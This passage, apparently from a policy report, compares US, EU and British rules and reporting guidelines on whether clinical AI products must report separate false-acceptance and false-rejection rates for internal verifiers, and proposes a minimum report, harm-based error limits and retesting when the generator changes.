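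The international counterpart is IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2012), or IEC 60601-2-47, which covers heart monitors that patients wear during daily life. If such a system analyses the ECG automatically, "minimal performance requirements for measurement and analysis functions apply". The standard includes tables for reporting sensitivity and positive predictivity, similar to those in EC57. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, but a manufacturer that claims to comply must meet its mandatory clauses. A possible successor for some of this equipment, CENELEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), was open for public comment as a draft until 16 September 2026.

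The clearest binding requirement to report two figures applies to ECG software available without a prescription. The federal rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use*, requires clinical testing that shows the detection algorithm's performance "as reported by sensitivity and either specificity or positive predictive value".

The choice in that wording matters. For a verifier, with "positive" meaning flagged, sensitivity is 1 − FAR and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of rejections that were justified. FRR then depends on the generator error rate e as well:

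FRR = [e × (1 − FAR) × (1 − PPV)] / [(1 − e) × PPV]

Verifier A has a sensitivity of 40% and a PPV of 66.7%. With those figures, its false rejection rate (FRR) is 5% if 20% of the readings in the test were wrong, but 0.4% if only 2% were wrong. A manufacturer that chose to report sensitivity and PPV would therefore also need to report the share of wrong readings so that a buyer could calculate the FRR.

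### Radiology triage software

Triage software checks scans for urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung, and alerts a clinician to read the scans that have them first. The software's special controls are binding federal rules, and their full text is in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations.

The manufacturer must describe "each major component or block" of the algorithms and test the device by itself. The labelling must summarise how effective the triage is and the "diagnostic accuracy of algorithms informing triage decision", with confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty. The rule doesn't mention sensitivity or specificity. Neighbouring rules for software that marks suspicious areas or helps to characterise them mention both, but only as examples of suitable measures, along with others such as the ROC curve.

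In practice, manufacturers of triage software report both false-positive and false-negative errors. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists sensitivity, specificity, the area under the ROC curve and time to notification among the usual measures. *From X-Rays to AI*, also from RAPS, gives the results for BriefCase, a cleared product that flags suspected pneumothorax. On 619 chest X-rays, 139 of them positive, BriefCase had a sensitivity of 94.2% (95% interval 89.9 to 97.8) and a specificity of 90.8% (88.1 to 93.1).

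A hospital can use those two numbers to estimate how many errors to expect. If 20 of every 1,000 of its X-rays show a pneumothorax, and the rates hold there, it should expect about one missed case and 90 false alerts per 1,000 X-rays, so roughly five in six alerts would be false. It could not have calculated this from the area under the curve, which was 0.969.

However, these are the error rates of the whole product. Imagine a product with the same results that contains a detector, which proposes alerts, and a verifier, which can cancel them. The final results are 131 true alerts and 44 false ones, but the two components could have produced them in very different ways:

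| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts proposed by the detector | 137 | 133 |
| False alerts proposed by the detector | 144 | 50 |
| True alerts cancelled by the verifier | 6 | 2 |
| False alerts cancelled by the verifier | 100 | 6 |
| Verifier's FAR | 44 / 144 = 31% | 44 / 50 = 88% |
| Verifier's FRR | 6 / 137 = 4.4% | 2 / 133 = 1.5% |
| Product's sensitivity | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Product's specificity | 90.8% | 90.8% |

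The verifier in Design 1 removes most of the false alerts, while Design 2's removes hardly any. This difference may not matter to a hospital that uses the product exactly as tested, but it matters when the manufacturer replaces the detector or when a new scanner produces images that the detector often misreads. If the detector in Design 2 starts proposing three times as many false alerts, nearly all of them will reach the staff.

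The phrase "algorithms informing triage decision" is broad enough to include a verifier that can cancel an alert. But a manufacturer could probably meet the rule as written by describing the verifier as a component and reporting only the accuracy of the combined algorithms.

Two newer rules in the same part of the eCFR come closer to separating components. A June 2025 rule for software that both detects and diagnoses findings requires results for the software alone, "separate from aided user performance". This separates the software's errors from those of the radiologist who uses it, but not a generator's errors from a verifier's. A June 2026 rule for another radiology device mentions "supporting algorithms", which could plausibly include a verifier, in a passage about current performance and validation.

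Triage software also has a safeguard that many verifiers lack. By definition, it can't remove a scan from the radiologist's queue, so if it misses a pneumothorax, a radiologist still reads the scan, only later. If a hospital releases every reading that its verifier accepts, nobody checks those readings again, and the same miss rate does more harm.

### Guidelines for research papers

Reporting guidelines are checklists for authors of medical papers. They have no legal force, but many journals expect authors to follow them.

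STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. It extends STARD, the general guideline from which FDA took its definition of a target condition. STARD calls for a cross-tabulation of the test's results against the reference standard, and for estimates of accuracy with their precision. Readers can calculate both error rates from the table, even if the authors emphasise only one.

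If the authors treat the verifier as the test under study, and whether each candidate was correct as the reference standard, the table gives the verifier's FAR and FRR directly. If they treat the whole diagnostic system as the test, the table shows only the errors that remained after the check, as in the two designs above.

TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that use large language models in healthcare. It comes closer to addressing automated evaluators because it says authors should report, where relevant, how well their measures of output quality correlate with human evaluation. This correlation is useful but doesn't reveal agreement bias. If a model scored every discharge summary two points too high, its scores would correlate perfectly with the human scores, but it would accept too many bad summaries at any fixed pass mark. The reporting item also concerns the measures researchers use in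 a study, which may be unrelated to a verifier built into the product.

The CHART statement (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. It asks authors to define what counts as a good answer and to explain how they evaluated the answers. Authors who used a language model as the grader would have to disclose this, but not the grader's false acceptance and false rejection rates.

DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early trials of AI decision support with real clinicians. It recommends reporting significant errors and malfunctions, including how often they occurred, their apparent causes and their possible effects on patients. It also recommends reporting how often users departed from the system's recommendations. These items could show how staff react to a verifier's alarms, which almost none of the studies in the previous section measured. But a trial could follow DECIDE-AI and still undercount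 false acceptances if it didn't also check a sample of accepted outputs.

### US rules for AI and health records

Some clinical software falls outside FDA's device rules. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decision is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption, so the chest X-ray system in the running example is a device. A tool that suggests treatments from a patient's notes might not be, in which case FDA's device requirements wouldn't apply to it or to any verifier inside it. FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026.

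For AI that does count as a device, FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends describing the device's models and reporting performance with its uncertainty, both overall and for relevant groups of patients. A reviewer could use the draft to ask about a verifier, but it doesn't make the verifier's FAR and FRR a standard part of every application.

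These documents mainly concern testing before sale. In September 2025, FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use, including how to detect a decline over time. The request creates no duties. Measuring performance in use matters for verifiers too because, as earlier sections showed, a FAR measured with one generator may not hold for the next.

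A separate federal rule, HTI-1, requires companies that make certified electronic health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including quantitative measures of validity and fairness. The federal health IT office finalised the rule in December 2023. It doesn't specify which measures to use, so one summary figure can be enough. In December 2025, the same office proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove these transparency requirements. Hospitals would then lose some information about generators but little about verifiers, because HTI-1 never required separate verifier rates.

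### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main technical duties on *high-risk* systems. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy level and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the accuracy level that the provider tested the system against and that users can expect.

The Act doesn't specify which metrics are relevant, so a provider could declare only verifier A's accuracy of 84%. A technical standard or a strict assessor could require both error rates, but the articles themselves do not.

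The Act requires the provider to explain how a system's software components build on one another, so a verifier should appear in the technical file. However, that file is for the authorities and the bodies that assess the product, and a provider can explain what a component does without measuring how often it fails.

The Act might also apply to the verifier itself. AI that serves as a *safety component* of a medical device can be high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. A company that sold a verifier separately, to catch errors in another manufacturer's product, might have to declare the verifier's own accuracy. A manufacturer that built the same verifier into its own product could probably declare just the accuracy of the whole product.

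These duties do not yet apply. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a group that includes most high-risk medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, so the 2028 duties may not take effect in their present form.

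### British rules and voluntary schemes

Great Britain has required more active monitoring of medical devices since June 2025, when new regulations on post-market surveillance took effect. Manufacturers must plan how to collect and assess evidence about their devices in use, and must report serious incidents. The regulations cover all kinds of devices, from implants to software, but don't prescribe sensitivity, specificity or any equivalent measure for a verifier.

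Incident reports are also a poor way to estimate FAR. If a verifier accepts a reading that misses a small lung nodule, the error may go unnoticed for years.

The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for the specialty, advises departments to keep monitoring AI tools after they start using them. A department might review only the scans on which a radiologist and the software disagree, because this takes the least time, but this form of discrepant resolution would miss the scans that both got wrong.

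The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that includes health systems and technology companies, publishes checklists and a template for a *model card*, a short summary of what a tool does and how it performed in tests. The template has space for results on usefulness, fairness and safety, and developers choose which metrics to enter. A vendor could use the card to report a verifier's FAR and FRR before a regulator requires it, and a hospital could ask for these rates before buying. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor with a lenient verifier has little reason to report them.

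### Requirements compared

In the table, "both rates" means sensitivity and specificity, FAR and FRR, or the counts needed to calculate them. An "internal checker" is a verifier or monitor that evaluates another component's output.

| Text | Force | Asks for both rates? | Covers internal checkers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, diagnostic test guidance (2007) | Recommendation | Yes, with the two-by-two table | Not by its terms, because it concerns conditions in patients |
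| FDA, arrhythmia alarms (2003) | Manufacturers must follow it or give equivalent assurance | Yes | Covers an alarm component inside a larger monitor, but one that watches the patient |
| AAMI, EC57 | Voluntary, though FDA recommends it | Sensitivity and positive predictivity; a false positive rate for some beats | Covers algorithms separately from systems, but only for ECG analysis |
| IEC, 60601-2-47 (2012) | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Tables for sensitivity and positive predictivity | Only ECG analysis |
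| US rule on over-the-counter ECG software | Binding | Sensitivity, plus either specificity or positive predictive value | Only the detection algorithm |
| eCFR, radiology triage software | Binding | Not by name; manufacturers usually report both | Requires a description of each major component, but no separate rates |
| eCFR, other radiology detection and diagnosis software | Binding | Names both as examples | Requires a description of each major component, but no separate rates |
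| STARD-AI (2025) | Voluntary; journals may expect it | Yes, through the cross-tabulation | Only if the checker is the test under study |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Voluntary; journals may expect it | No | Asks how automated measures correlate with human evaluation |
| CHART (2025) | Voluntary; journals may expect it | No | Asks how researchers evaluated answers |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Voluntary; journals may expect it | No; asks for the rate of significant errors | Only if researchers notice and report its errors |
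| FDA, decision support guidance (2026) | Recommendation on which software is a device | No | No |
| FDA, draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (2025) | Draft recommendation | Not as a fixed pair for every device | Descriptions of models, but no standard request for a checker's rates |
| FDA, request for comments on real-world performance (2025) | None | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Binding for most high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless amended | No; "accuracy metrics" without naming them | Possibly, if the checker is a separate safety component |
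| HTI-1 rule on health record software | Binding on certified developers; removal proposed in December 2025 | No | No |
| British post-market surveillance regulations | Binding | No | No |
| Royal College of Radiologists, advice on monitoring | Professional advice | No fixed pair for checkers | Concerns the AI tool as a whole |
| Coalition for Health AI, model card | Voluntary | No; developers choose the metrics | Only if the developer includes the checker |

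## How separate error reporting could be made a condition of clinical use

None of the rules in the previous section requires a manufacturer to measure how often a verifier inside its product accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects correct ones. A regulator, journal or hospital that wanted to add this requirement would have to decide what the report must contain, how low the error rates must be, and who would check them.

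### A minimum report

Much of the error report could follow STARD-AI, the guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes it as a minimum set of criteria. The guideline's items apply to a verifier if the verifier is the test being studied.

The table shows such a report, completed for verifier A. The numbers in the last column refer to items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. "Inference" marks a requirement that has no published source but follows from the evidence in earlier sections. The product details and subgroup results are invented.

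| Item | Entry for verifier A | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use and version | Checks AI readings of adult chest X-rays before release; verifier 1.0, generator 2.3 | 3 and 13; naming the generator's version is an inference |
| Meaning of "positive" | The verifier accepted the reading | Inference |
| Threshold | Accept at a confidence of 0.5 or more; fixed before the test | 15c |
| Generator error rate | 200/1,000 = 20% (18–23%) | Inference; 28 asks whether the test cases resemble those in actual use |
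| Four counts | Correct: 760 accepted, 40 rejected. Wrong: 120 accepted, 80 rejected | 30 |
| FAR and FRR with 95% intervals | FAR 120/200 = 60% (53–67%); FRR 40/800 = 5% (3.7–6.8%) | 31; FDA's 2007 guidance asks for both rates together |
| Missing or indeterminate verdicts | 0/1,000 | 20 for missing, 19 for indeterminate |
| Own-error dependence | Same model as the generator; odds ratio 1.5 | Inference, using the measure from Jin and colleagues |
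| Subgroups | Missed pneumothorax: 7/10 accepted = 70% (39–89%) | 23, but only "if undertaken" |
| Reference standard | Agreed reading of three radiologists who did not see the verdicts | 16a, 16b and 17b |
| Residual error | 120/880 = 13.6% (11.5–16.1%) | Inference |
| Audit plan after launch | Review 300 random accepted readings each quarter, and all rejected ones | Inference; 40b asks only whether outputs remain available for evaluation |

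The words "if undertaken" let a developer leave out subgroups altogether. One research team's completed checklist for an AI test that analyses sound gives no page number for error analysis and fairness, for the intended sample size, or for whether outputs can be audited. Such gaps seem common. *TRIAGE* reports that papers on diagnostic AI frequently omit how the researchers chose the threshold, how they handled missing data, and how uncertain the results are. These items would have to be compulsory in a minimum report.

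Own-error dependence is the hardest item to measure, but a developer could get a rough value with three models from different families. Verifier A and an outside verifier would each judge wrong readings from A's own model and from a third model. Suppose A accepts 60% of its own model's wrong readings and 45% of the third model's, while the outside verifier accepts 50% and 45%. A's odds of accepting a wrong reading are then 1.83 times as high when it comes from A's own model as when it comes from the third model. The outside verifier's odds are 1.22 times as high, so part of the difference arises because wrong readings from A's model are harder to catch in general. Dividing 1.83 by 1.22 gives the odds ratio of 1.5 in the table.

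### Deriving a limit from tolerable harm

A hospital needs to know whether the reported error rates are low enough. It can calculate the limit from the amount of harm it will tolerate. Suppose it tolerates one harmed patient per 1,000 accepted readings, and expects one in 20 of the wrong readings that reach a clinician to cause harm. The highest tolerable residual error, r, is then 0.001 / 0.05 = 2%.

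Rearranging the formula for residual error gives the highest FAR that keeps it within r:

Highest FAR = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − e) / e] × (1 − FRR)

For a generator error rate (e) of 20% and an FRR of 5%, this is (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.8 / 0.2) × 0.95, or about 7.8%. Of the 1,000 X-ray readings, the verifier accepts 760 correct ones and can accept at most 15 of the 200 wrong ones. Verifier A accepts 120 wrong readings and verifier B accepts 24, so both fail.

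The limit depends heavily on the generator, as the next table shows for an FRR of 5%.

| Generator error rate | Highest FAR for 2% residual error | Highest FAR for 1% residual error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 17% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 37% | 18% |
| 2% | 95% | 47% |

A regulator therefore can't sensibly set one FAR limit for all products. It could instead limit residual error and let each manufacturer calculate the FAR its generator requires. But a generator that errs only 2% of the time already meets the 2% limit alone, so it would still meet the limit with a verifier that rejected 5% of readings at random. In that case the rule should also require evidence that the verifier rejects wrong readings at a higher rate than correct ones.

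A cautious regulator would apply the limit to the top of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. With 200 wrong readings in the test, a verifier could then accept at most seven (3.5%) and still show that its FAR is below 7.8%.

The limit also depends on how often errors cause harm. If half of missed collapsed lungs led to harm, instead of one in 20, the same tolerance would allow a residual error of 0.2% for that finding. Clinicians would have to estimate these shares, and they will often disagree, so the report should state the assumption next to the limit.

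### Who supports mandatory monitoring

No organisation seems to have argued publicly for or against requiring error rates to be reported for verifiers inside medical products. The closest debate is about monitoring AI devices after launch. The FDA's *Request for Public Comment* on that subject drew more than 100 responses, according to MedTech Dive.

Patient advocates have called for stronger reporting. Andrea Downing, president of the patient-rights nonprofit Light Collective, wrote that patients experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion, which traditional metrics rarely capture. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) calls for standards that include performance metrics and thresholds for further evaluation. The association wants vendors to be responsible for monitoring, and it wants FDA to exempt clinical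 decision support tools that don't count as devices. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring.

Device makers mostly opposed new universal duties. AdvaMed, a trade group, argued that existing quality-management rules provide for surveillance, and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association favored special monitoring only in special circumstances. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* takes a middle position, proposing to monitor only devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients.

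Stanford HAI goes furthest, suggesting that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. Developers of the brain-bleed monitor described earlier helped write that brief, so they have a stake in the idea, though this doesn't make it wrong.

Hospitals and vendors each have a reason to leave checking a verifier to the other, but both need to do it. Only the vendor can test the verifier before sale, and only the hospital can check a sample of the outputs the verifier accepts for local patients.

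### Where a duty could apply

| Point | Who would check | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal submission | Editors and peer reviewers | Time to complete and review the form | Unpublished products and later versions |
| Device application | FDA or another regulator | A labelled test set and expert reviewers | Software outside device rules; local conditions |
| Labelling | The regulator, then buyers | Little, once the test results exist | Changes after release |
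| Hospital purchasing | The hospital's AI or purchasing committee | A local test, and staff who can interpret it | Products bought by hospitals without such staff |
| Accreditation | A professional body | Inspections and record-keeping | Unaccredited facilities; problems between inspections |
| Surveillance after launch | Manufacturers, hospitals and the regulator | Repeated audits of accepted outputs | Harm before the audit detects a problem |

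Journals could act soonest because they already use checklists. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*, a literature review, reports that more than 200 biomedical journals endorse the original STARD guideline and that following it improves reporting. However, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from using it. Adding a section on verifiers would make it longer.

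Requiring the report in a device application would have more force, because FDA could make the report a special control, as it did for heart-rhythm alarms. But this would depend on FDA reviewing applications more closely than it often does. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, cites a study of 903 authorised AI devices in which fewer than a third reported performance by sex and fewer than a quarter by age. Paragon Health Institute adds that FDA has too few expert staff and doesn't review some risky software at all, such as sepsis predictors that hospitals build for themselves.

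Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires a new product to be substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Price explains that small differences can accumulate over several such comparisons. A verifier's FAR could rise by two percentage points with each version, and every version might still look equivalent to the last. The FDA could prevent this by also requiring each version's FAR to stay within a fixed limit.

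Labelling would show buyers the results at little extra cost. A residual error figure alone could mislead a hospital whose generator makes more errors than it did in the vendor's test, so the label should also give FAR, FRR and the generator error rate. The hospital could then recalculate residual error for its own patients.

Hospitals could require the same figures in purchase contracts without waiting for a new law, and this may be the only option for software that device rules don't cover. No published estimate of the cost seems to exist. If three radiologists each spend two minutes on a reading, labelling 1,000 readings takes 100 hours. If the generator errs 2% of the time, finding 200 wrong readings would mean labelling about 10,000, which takes about 1,000 hours. A large hospital group might manage that, but the American Hospital Association says that some rural and safety-net hospitals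 lack the staff for ongoing measurement, and that many of them have not deployed AI tools as a result.

A single accrediting body could review a vendor's evidence on behalf of many hospitals, which would reduce duplicate reviews. Stanford HAI proposes the American College of Radiology for this role, and the College has begun developing an accreditation process for AI tools. An inspector could also confirm that a hospital audits accepted outputs, which a vendor's report can't show.

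Surveillance after launch is the only one of these points that would measure a verifier's errors in continuing use. The current US system relies mainly on reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Price cites a study of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, and most reports described the error only as a "malfunction". This weakens AdvaMed's argument that existing rules are enough. Even a complete set of incident reports would not give a FAR, because it would leave out the errors that the verifier caught.

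Only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Dolin, Li and colleagues, who wrote the paper, want monitoring tests to have stated error rates, so that a hospital knows how often a test would raise a false alarm or miss a real decline. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources on monitoring methods, but only nine described methods that had been tested or used in a clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were among the most common measures, though few sources gave a reason for using them.

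*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a health system that combined experiments, clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking to oversee an agent built into its patient records. This suggests that a well-resourced organisation can monitor an agent continuously, but not that a small hospital could afford to.

Combining the device application with surveillance after launch would probably be most effective, because the application can set an error limit and surveillance can show whether the product still meets it. Purchase contracts could cover software that the FDA doesn't review.

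### Why a change of model should trigger retesting

A verifier needs a new test when it is paired with a new generator, even if the verifier itself has not changed. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to check solutions to mathematics problems. Its false acceptance rate (FAR) was 32% for wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weaker generators often contained contradictions or other surface errors, while those from stronger generators tended to follow consistently from an early mistake and so looked sound.

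A change of this size could cancel the benefit of a better generator. Suppose a hospital's upgrade halves the generator error rate from 20% to 10%, but FAR rises from 32% to 83% while FRR stays at 5%. Out of every 1,000 readings, the verifier would then pass 83 wrong ones to clinicians instead of 64, and residual error would rise from 7.8% to 8.8%. These rates come from mathematics tasks and may not apply to X-rays, but a hospital can't know without retesting.

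The example also weakens the Medical Device Manufacturers Association's argument that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry lower risk and not need monitoring. A verifier's FAR can more than double when the generator changes, even if the verifier itself stays the same.

The duty should also cover changes to prompts, thresholds and the verdicts a verifier may give. In the web-agent experiments, removing the "partial success" label raised FAR. If an outside company hosts either model, the contract would need to require notice of updates, since the hospital might not otherwise learn of them.

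FDA already has a suitable mechanism, the *predetermined change control plan*. In its original application, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new submission. Such a plan could allow a new generator only if the upper bound of the confidence interval for FAR stays below the limit.

For short answers, much of the retest could reuse old labels. If radiologists have already agreed on what each stored X-ray shows, a program can compare the new generator's answers with theirs. But as the generator improves, it will misread fewer of the stored X-rays, so the collection has to grow. For discharge summaries and other long texts, clinicians would have to label the new outputs.

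### Objections to a mandate

Patient outcomes should decide whether a hospital keeps using a product. Price cites Sara Gerke and colleagues, who want regulators to treat medical AI as a whole system. He also cites evidence that reported problems with how people used AI devices were four times as likely to harm patients as technical problems. But outcomes take time to appear, and they don't show which part of a product failed. They can also mislead, because a warning that leads staff to prevent harm may later look like a false alarm. Andersen and colleagues note that AI that influences the outcomes it predicts can seem to get worse even when it is stable. A product's overall error rates might be enough if it never changed and every hospital used it exactly as tested, but software rarely stays the same for long.

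A discharge summary or treatment plan may also have no single correct version. A developer can still divide the text into statements, have several clinicians label each one, and report how often the clinicians disagreed. If no trustworthy reference standard exists, the developer should call the figures agreement rates, as the FDA recommends for diagnostic tests.

Errors in the labels matter most for good verifiers. Suppose a verifier has a true FAR of 5% and an FRR of 5%, and the clinicians mislabel 16 (2%) of the 800 correct candidates as wrong. The verifier accepts about 15 of these 16, along with 10 of the 200 candidates that really are wrong. Its measured FAR is about 25 / 216, or 12%, so it would fail the 7.8% limit even though its true FAR is below it. A second panel could prevent this by rereading every candidate labelled as wrong, without seeing the verdicts.

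Errors that cause rare harms take many cases to find. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and the generator misses 5% of those, a hospital would find one such error per 1,000 ordinary X-rays, so it would need 60,000 to find 60. It could instead run the generator on 1,200 past X-rays known to show a collapsed lung and expect to find 60 errors. Several hospitals could also pool their results, as Paragon Health Institute proposes for AI devices generally. For harms that are still too rare, the report should give the upper limit and the number of errors tested, so that a buyer can see how little the test could rule out.

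A fixed limit also gives vendors a reason to tune their products to the test or make the test easier. If a vendor added 200 obvious errors to verifier A's test and A caught them all, its FAR would fall from 60% to 30% with no improvement in the product. Paragon Health Institute's plan to retest some devices periodically on their original test data would cost little and reveal changes in their outputs, but a vendor could tune its product to data it had already seen. An independent laboratory could choose the cases and keep some secret. The Coalition for Health AI has recommended a network of such laboratories, though Paragon Health Institute objects to the expense of new, independent tests for every type of device. A smaller set of secret cases, combined with audits of accepted outputs after launch, would probably catch the worst manipulation for less money.

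The requirement would burden small developers, because labelling 1,000 readings takes a start-up as many hours as it takes a large company. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring the full report only where a false acceptance could seriously harm a patient, and by supplying shared test sets. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) suggests monitoring abilities that a model uses across many tasks instead of each task separately, which could also reduce the work. This may work less well for verifiers, since their error rates can vary widely between tasks, as they did in the agent experiments.

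Finally, a strict limit on false acceptances can increase false alarms. Suppose the manufacturer of verifier B raises the threshold to meet the 2% limit on residual error. This lowers FAR from 12% to 5.5% but raises FRR from 17% to 30%. The verifier would then reject 43% of all readings instead of 31%, and most of those rejections would be false alarms. A regulator should therefore pair the limit with a cap on the share of readings that a product may send for review, which each hospital could lower to fit its staffing. A manufacturer that couldn't meet both would have to improve the generator or the verifier. If the generator's error rate fell to 10%, verifier B would meet the limit at its original threshold, with a residual error of 1.6%, provided the new generator's errors were no harder to catch.
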